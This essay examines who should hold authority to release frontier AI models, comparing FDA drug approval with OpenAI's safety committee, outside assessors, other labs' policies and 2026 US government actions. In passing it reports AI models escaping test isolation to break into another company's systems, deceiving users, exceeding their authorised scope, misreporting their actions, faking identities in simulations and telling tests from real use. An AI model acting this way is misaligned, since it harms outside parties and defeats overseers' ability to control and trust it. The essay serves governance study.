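# Separating release authority from the developers of safety-critical AI systems

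## What does it mean to take the release decision away from the developer?

Release authority over an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the power to decide that people may begin to use it. The company that trains a model normally holds this power. It tests the model, judges the results and picks the launch date. Separating release authority from the developer means giving the decision to an independent approver, a person or body that does not answer to the team that built the model and whose consent is required for release. Drug companies have worked this way for decades. Whether developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, should do so too became a pressing political question in 2026, when the US government restricted one company's models and asked another company to hold back a release. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from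 the advocacy group ARI, recounts both events.

### From training to release

A model comes into use in stages. Training sets its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sorts the company's safeguards by stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once its own staff use the model (internal deployment), and protection against misuse once customers get it. Customers often get access in two waves, a limited preview for selected users and then general release. Each later update gives people a somewhat different system.

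Someone who controls only the public release of a model controls less than the phrase "release authority" suggests, because the developer may already be using the model internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that this internal use shapes which systems the public later gets and how soon.

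The release channel matters as well as the stage. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. With an API, the company can update or withdraw every instance at once if something goes wrong, which is why *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists gradual release through a hosted API as a safety measure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes publishing the weights as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but nobody can reverse that step. Once the weights are public, fixes reach only users who install them, and a few steps of further training can often remove the model's refusals.

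Developers sometimes combine the two channels. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models and co-wrote that framework, first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This sequence depends on keeping the weights secure until they are published. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

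### Authority as opposed to influence

Many people influence a release without having authority over it. An adviser can recommend delay, but management can release anyway. An evaluator tests the model and reports the results. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. This access is unusually deep, but the organisations only evaluate, and OpenAI still makes the release decision. An auditor checks whether a company followed its stated procedures. Liability applies later, when a court makes the company pay for harm somebody has already suffered. The prospect of paying may well change what a developer decides, but it doesn't give anyone else authority over the release.

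*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the most useful definition of the stronger arrangement, which it calls approval regulation. A regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking some further step, such as putting a product on sale, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. The power to require tests and the power to grant approval support each other. The regulator can dictate how firms test because it needs the results to decide on approval, and firms comply because they want approval for this product and the next. A 2023 US executive order required developers of the largest models to report certain test results to the government, but receiving them gave the government no power over release.

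An approver can also do more than approve or reject a release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a "release gate" in which companies first share their own test results and independent bodies then run tests. A regulator can then authorise deployment, ask for more tests or safeguards, or send the model back for more training.

### When silence means yes

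Release authority comes in two forms, and the difference lies in what happens when the approver does nothing. Under an approval requirement, nothing goes out until the approver says yes. Under a veto, the release goes ahead unless the approver says no. (Carpenter and Ezell use "veto" for both.)

US drug law moved from a veto to an approval requirement in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Frances Kelsey joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a medical reviewer in August 1960. About a month later, she received an application from the firm Merrell to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. Kelsey explains in her FDA-published memoir that a drug was then approved automatically if the agency raised no objection within sixty days, even if it had just forgotten. The agency had twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewing applications, several of them half-time.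 Somebody sent them a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, but Kelsey understood that a drug had once been approved by default anyway.

Frances Kelsey and two colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, a chemist and a pharmacologist, each found gaps in Merrell's application to sell thalidomide, and the agency kept telling the company that the application was incomplete. By November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had connected the drug with severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in April 1962. About 10,000 infants were affected worldwide, compared with 17 reported cases in the United States, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’*.

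The veto worked, partly because this was only Kelsey's second application and she had no backlog. A tired reviewer with forty files could have let the drug through without forming a view of it. Congress removed that possibility. Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, the FDA's anniversary account, reports that the 1962 law gave the agency 180 days to review an application, ended automatic approval and required an affirmative decision before any new drug went on sale.

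The 17 American cases point to a different weakness. Merrell needed no approval to distribute the drug for "investigational" use, and had already distributed it to more than 1,200 physicians and some 15,000 to 20,000 patients. The AI equivalent would be a rule that requires approval for general release but not for a preview, however many people receive it.

A veto is sometimes reasonable, and the FDA still uses one for the start of human trials. Under its *IND Application Procedures*, a trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency orders a hold. Trials involve few people and are closely monitored, so failing to stop a dangerous drug does less harm there than it would on the open market.

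The choice of default matters more when the approver has fewer staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* reports agreement across the political spectrum that it has too few people and too little money. If such a body had a veto with a deadline, overload would let models through unexamined, whereas if its approval were required, finished models would be left waiting.

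### How far away the approver stands

Approval of a release can be "independent" of the developer to very different degrees, starting from no separation. Amazon's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), leaves the "go/no-go decision" to senior leadership, and the people warned when a model crosses a danger threshold include the senior vice president in charge of the team that built it. Five other common arrangements provide some separation, and each can be judged by who appoints the approver, who pays it, who can remove it and what information it can access.

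| Approver | Who appoints it | Who pays it | Who can dismiss it | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another team in the company | Management | The company | Management | Potentially everything, if management agrees |
| Board committee | The board | The company | The board, or whoever elects it | What management reports, plus what the committee demands |
| Paid outside firm | The developer | The developer | The developer, by not renewing the contract | What the contract allows |
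| Licensed verifier | The developer from an official list, or the government | Usually the developer | The government, by withdrawing the licence; the developer too, if it may switch | What the licensing rules oblige the developer to show |
| Regulator | The government | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The government or the legislature | What the law compels the developer to hand over |

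OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay or halt the company's releases. No country needs a new law for a developer to set up such a committee or contract with an outside firm. But an outside firm may not be fully independent if it relies on developers for income, because it will want further contracts. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, but these address the interests of individual assessors, not those of the firm.

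One proposed fix is the Independent Verification Organization (IVO), a private auditor whose licence the government could revoke. Third Way names IVOs and CAISI as the two candidates for vetting models before release. ARI notes that no independent market for this work exists yet, and proposes that the government do it first and gradually hand it over to private auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one developer's blueprint for regulation, goes further. It suggests that with only about five frontier developers to cover, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. Regulators also have ties to the industries they oversee. Kelsey remembered a steady flow of FDA reviewers into jobs at drug firms, which wanted the same skills.

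### The case for separation

Four premises carry the argument.

Developers are under commercial pressure to release their models. A company has already paid for training when it decides whether to release a model, and an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. ARI says that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments. ARI campaigns for regulation, and "worked around" is a judgement, but the commercial incentive is clear. In the formal models that Carpenter and Ezell review, the regulator sets a higher standard for launch than the firm would set for itself, and the firm tests more as a result.

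Developers also compete, so a company whose managers would prefer to wait may lose ground to its rivals if it does. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, said this put it at a competitive disadvantage, and asked for rules that would bind its rivals too.

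Much of the harm from a bad release falls on people who had no part in the decision, and a model can also harm such people before its release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a separate company. An approver who reviewed models only at general release would have been too late to prevent this.

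People also grow attached to what they have made, and can misjudge it without acting in bad faith. Kelsey wrote that many drug companies "genuinely feel that they have a really good drug" and had high hopes after all the work of an application. She suspected that Merrell's file was so poor because success in Europe had made approval look like a formality.

The premises support different choices of approver. If developers' attachment to their own system were the only problem, a sceptical colleague from another team could approve the release. But that colleague is also under commercial pressure, and avoiding it requires someone whose income does not depend on the launch. Competition requires an approver with power over every serious rival, since a strict board committee at one company may only hand the market to the others. Harm to outsiders requires an approver who answers to them. Someone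 who accepts the premises about attachment and commercial pressure, but doubts those about competition and outsiders, can reasonably settle for a well-protected board committee.

### The developer knows the system best

The main reply is that the developer knows the model better than an outsider does. The developer chose the training data, watched the model's behaviour change over months and employs most of the people who could interpret a strange test result. ARI, which is critical of self-regulation, concedes that the companies have deep technical expertise. An outsider may approve a model with a flaw that an insider would have caught, or block a model over a result that an insider could have explained.

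Thalidomide partly supports the reply, because it shows that an approver knows only what reaches it. The drug could cause a painful and sometimes lasting nerve condition, and European manufacturers already warned about it. The American reviewers did not know this until Kelsey came across a letter in a British medical journal that had arrived weeks late.

There are two reasons not to leave the release decision with the developer, despite its knowledge of the system. The first is that this knowledge has limits. According to *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), the provider knows the model best but does not know the full setting in which each customer uses it. The second, more important reason is that it is easier to give the developer's information to an outside decision-maker than to make the developer impartial, because a rule can oblige a developer to hand over its evidence but cannot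 make it indifferent to its own revenue.

A safety case is the usual way to move the release decision away from the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term for an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states the claim, sets out the reasoning and attaches the evidence, and the approver looks for weak steps. The burden of proof therefore falls on the developer, who knows the system best. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, but for AI they remain mostly an ambition. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation is hard when each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody planned.

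Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug approval works because reviewers know roughly what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have statistics for measuring it. Frontier AI has little of either, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus to rely on. Tse and colleagues add that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. These problems make an outside approver's judgment less reliable, but they affect the developer's judgment about as much, so they are a poor argument for leaving the decision with the developer.

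### Two ways to be wrong

Any approver, inside or outside the company, can mistakenly release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. The FDA faced the same two risks after 1962. *Orphans in the Market* describes how the agency weighed approving unsafe drugs against delaying life-saving ones, and emphasized examination before sale. Delaying a model can also cause harm, because a security team that cannot get a capable model cannot use it to find vulnerabilities in its own software.

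Suppose a model has probability *p* of being dangerous. Releasing it does damage *D* if it is dangerous, and withholding it causes a loss *C* if it is safe. The expected loss is *p* × *D* from releasing and (1 − *p*) × *C* from withholding, so releasing is the better choice when *p* is below *C* / (*C* + *D*). If *D* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1 percent.

If the developer would bear all of *C* but only a tenth of *D*, its threshold rises to about 9 percent, and it will release models that everyone else would want withheld. If it bore only a tenth of *both*, its threshold would return to 1 percent. Customers also lose something when a good model is withheld, so the outsider premise holds only if developers capture a larger share of the gain from a release than they bear of the damage. Officials may lean toward withholding models, since the public blames them for a visible disaster and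 seldom notices a useful product that arrived late.

The threshold depends on how the model is released. If being able to switch off a hosted model reduced the damage from 99 times *C* to nine times *C*, the threshold would rise from 1 percent to 10 percent. Developers can't switch off a model once its weights are published, so Tse and colleagues want them to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

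These quantities are all hard to estimate. If an approver never states a threshold, others can only guess which error it is making. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes vetting, makes this complaint about the models that the US government held back in 2026 and later allowed to be released: "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release", or what would have made them safe enough.

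## Who can stop a release inside an AI company today?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives decide when a frontier model is ready. Unlike the other two, OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board, that can delay or halt a release the executives want. This makes OpenAI the best case for studying how well a veto inside a company works.

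### The steps at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by enabling someone with only basic training to make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" when it creates an unprecedented danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without sufficient safeguards. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development, even if it plans no release.

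Staff test the model against these thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, then assesses the risk and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the SSC oversees its decisions. OpenAI (2025) described the same sequence in an update on its voluntary commitments, written for that year's AI summit in Paris.

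The Safety Advisory Group provides expert judgement but has no authority over releases. If the group wants stronger safeguards and the leadership disagrees, the leadership's decision stands unless the SSC intervenes. A release therefore requires the leadership's approval but not the SSC's.

### Which rules are in force

The *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, six months before OpenAI reorganised. *Not For Private Gain* (2026), a report by critics of the reorganisation, found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework since, despite promising to review it at least once a year. Someone who reads only the framework will not learn that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) now belongs to the board of a separate nonprofit, or that it can stop a release.

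In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so both documents apply.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. The newer document lacks the promise to stop development at the Critical threshold, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts under the newer document, while the older one commits the company to working with them. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer, looser rules, and the critics worry that this casts doubt on the company's commitment to anything found only in the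 older ones.

The criticism is fair about who must do what, but less fair about which harms count. The *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document applies from more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and adds manipulation of the public and loss of control over a model to the risks.

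OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold in the summer of 2026. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the April 2025 text specifies none. In August, OpenAI made a preliminary finding that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical cyber capabilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned training run and began preparing a new version of the framework. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI announced that it had restarted the run on 28 August, with the new version still unpublished.

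OpenAI can answer that it had named its safeguards by then, including isolated test environments, stronger protection of the weights and extra monitoring. The critics reply that OpenAI improvised them under pressure, although the framework called for them to be ready in advance. Both points can be true. The weakness is that the leaders who want the training run to continue also judge whether the condition for continuing it has been met.

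### How the SSC got its veto

OpenAI has shared release decisions with Microsoft, its largest investor, through a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first disputed this. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, describes the same episode and reports that OpenAI's directors heard of it from an employee. Microsoft already had the model, so only its agreement with OpenAI could keep it from launching without approval.

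The SSC began as an advisory group. OpenAI (2024) announced in May 2024 that it would make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. As chief executive, Altman was therefore helping to write advice about his own decisions. Five senior employees also sat on the committee, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and safety systems. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

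After the review, the company removed this conflict. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, announced that the SSC would become an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, while Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer listed as members. The committee also gained the power, together with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

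The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the arrangement in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its nonprofit-controlled business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the two officials obtained before letting the change proceed. The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and can also remove them. In decisions about safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, not shareholders' profits. The SSC stayed with the nonprofit and can require the corporation to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.

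In 2024, the SSC existed at the discretion of OpenAI's board, which could have dissolved it. The company has now promised two state governments that it will keep these terms, and it would have to answer to them if it didn't.

The exact extent of the power is unclear. Not For Private Gain describes it as an approval right over the corporation's actions "relating to safety and security". That sounds like an approval requirement, whereas a power to delay or halt is only a veto. The difference is large for a committee of part-time directors facing frequent releases. The critics have asked OpenAI to publish the contract that contains the right and its reading of "safety and security", but it has published neither.

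### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure. In the passages that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said that on many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that waiting for an answer had also delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

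Even the critics call this record encouraging, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or over what concern. Two formal requests might mean that the company usually brings the committee models that are ready, or that the committee seldom looks hard enough to object. Because there has been no pushback, nobody yet knows what happens when executives badly want to launch a model and the committee refuses.

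Kolter is the only director of OpenAI's nonprofit who does not also sit on the corporation's board, according to Not For Private Gain. Every other member of the SSC therefore owes duties to the company whose releases the committee may have to stop. The agreements with the attorneys general required OpenAI to add a second director who serves only the nonprofit within a year of its restructuring in late October 2025. Ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI had not named one. It had appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer.

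The agreements partly address this overlap. Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties, and the rule that only the mission counts also applies to safety decisions on the corporation's board. A conscientious director could follow that rule, but would have to set aside an interest they still have, and outsiders cannot check whether they did.

Staffing may matter more than overlap. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the SSC oversee the company, although the nonprofit had hired people for grant-making and general operations. OpenAI says the SSC can draw on the company's own experts. In 2024 it promised the SSC briefings from company leadership on safety evaluations for major releases, regular technical reports, and regular contact with the safety and security teams. This information is useful, but the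 people providing it work for the executives whose decisions the SSC reviews. By contrast, when Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide at the FDA, a chemist and a pharmacologist from the agency reviewed the application with her.

A committee that depends on company briefings can miss problems that the company has not noticed or does not mention. Critics could not establish whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had heard about earlier containment failures at OpenAI before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

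### The release that OpenAI called off

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to the statement quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of how it reported the actions it had taken.

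The reason for the decision is clearer than who made it. Jain, who gave the explanation, is an employee and not a member of the SSC. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part and does not mention the committee. Management most likely stopped the model before the committee needed to, but these statements do not rule out a private request from the SSC. The case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can refuse a release, but we can learn little from it about the committee's veto.

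The *Preparedness Framework* would not obviously have required the refusal. OpenAI lists deception among the risks that need more research, under models that undermine their own safeguards, rather than among its three tracked capabilities. Deception counts there only if the model also reaches the High or Critical level in a tracked capability, and OpenAI must then show that its safeguards would still work. So the "bar" was at least partly a standard that outsiders could not find in the framework.

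Calling off the launch was expensive for OpenAI. Jackson notes that the news came just before the company's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which makes it less plausible that the decision was a publicity stunt, as some people suspected. Jackson credits the company but objects that it should not be the one to decide, since a rival under the same pressure might choose differently. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave some support to this objection that same day. It reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. For example, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to suspect that it was in a simulation,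 though it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

The refusal is also limited evidence because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is a worse product for paying customers, so their interests and the public's aligned in this case. A harder test would be a model that customers love and that endangers only outsiders, which is the case people want an independent approver for.

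### Assessors inside the building

OpenAI has also let outsiders examine its models closely. Anthropic had pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and on 12 September 2026 Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. By then a misaligned model might already have caused harm inside the company. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which an evaluator cannot judge from the model alone.

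OpenAI then reached agreements with four embedded assessors in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes all four assignments, and Transluce and Apollo have published their own terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
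| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to find and fix problems in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Sets its own priorities within one large training run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; accepts no payment |

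These assessors can see things that outsiders normally cannot. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff may use several models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use. They may also read the models' unedited reasoning and OpenAI's alignment tests, records of earlier training and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will publish those requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

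Publication is also conditional. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and may ask for non-public information to be removed. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, bar OpenAI from requesting a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. They also bar Apollo from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had published principles for outside assessors that included time for the company to fix a problem before the public hears of it.

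None of the published terms gives an assessor a say over a release. They cover access and reporting, and the work follows its own timetable, with no launch depending on it. Adding a veto would not be enough as long as OpenAI decides what the assessors may look at, because it could leave an approver with too little evidence to justify a refusal.

Critics mostly complained about access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Von Arx cares about these conversations because employees tell investigators about things the investigators have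 overlooked. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to take back quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Transluce states plainly that the access in its own pilot is not comparable to an employee's, which supports the critics on the facts. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody forced it to, but insists that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. He also writes that Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

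By early December, one of the assessors was objecting publicly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). The dispute is at least visible, partly because Apollo's agreement gives it the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the pilot.

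The most promising term is that Transluce will give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings and can take disputes about access directly to the committee. The committee can veto a release but has little independent information. Transluce's findings would give it evidence about OpenAI's models that OpenAI's executives had not prepared, making it less dependent on briefings. The assessors have no veto themselves, but together with the committee they might come close to an independent approver, provided that the committee has someone with the time to read the reports.

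### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's counterpart to the *Preparedness Framework* is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, which the company has since revised, staff wrote one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, made the final decision on whether the company could go ahead. Adding a second approver helps if that person is willing to refuse. But both were senior insiders, so the arrangement offered some protection against a hasty judgement and very little against commercial pressure.

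Anthropic also has a body outside management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic designed the trust so that they would eventually choose a majority of the company's directors. The 2024 policy required the two executives to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust before moving forward, but it did not require the trust's consent. A trustee who disliked a release could help elect different directors later but could not stop that release. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement.

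In December 2026 Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers may use a newly trained frontier model, EconoTimes reported. The wait comes before any public launch and gives people time to find a problem and object, but it does not in itself give anyone the power to say no.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came closer to an approval requirement. Once a model reached one of the framework's danger thresholds, the company would not make it generally available until a corporate governance body had found the safety case adequate. But the bodies it named were all Google's own, such as the AGI Safety Council, which Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg leads. The requirement also did not cover previews, since it applied only to general availability.

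Google had the stricter default, while OpenAI has the more independent approver. Neither company combines the two, although no law prevents it. OpenAI could do so by publishing a rule that it will not release a frontier model until its Safety and Security Committee has voted to approve the release.

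## Which governments already decide whether a model may be released?

No US statute requires frontier developers to get anyone else's consent before releasing a model. In the summer of 2026, the US government nevertheless forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and had OpenAI keep another in limited preview until officials cleared it. China's rules require companies to register public AI services with the state. The European Union asks developers of general-purpose models for documents and risk assessments but lets them release without permission.

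### A voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it from the public. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that the US government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies tested it instead. President Donald Trump responded by signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

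The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The period was 90 days in a draft from May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

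Trump relied on his general powers as president and cited no statute about AI. Section 3(c) bars reading the framework to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that he had little choice, since courts would quickly have blocked a permit system that no statute authorized. Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that disputes the NSA's designation cannot appeal under the order.

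On paper, then, the order provides for evaluation and leaves release authority with the developer.

### Ninety minutes' notice

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 was for selected users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards before launch.

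Three days later, on a Friday at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction applied even to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

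Lutnick used export control law, which the Commerce Department more often applies to goods such as advanced chips. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department inform a company that particular exports need a licence. Such "is informed" letters take effect immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department had sent them fairly regularly to chip companies but had never used one to control access to an AI model.

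It is doubtful that the law extends that far. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible" but sees a gap in it. A model's weights are a technology that a company could export, but when a customer abroad queries a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and only the answer is sent abroad. US export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend the controls to such use. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog treats the question as unsettled.

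Members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

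### What the government knew

Lutnick's letter named a legal category of danger but gave no facts to support it. According to Reuters, as cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), the letter mentioned possible use by military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details.

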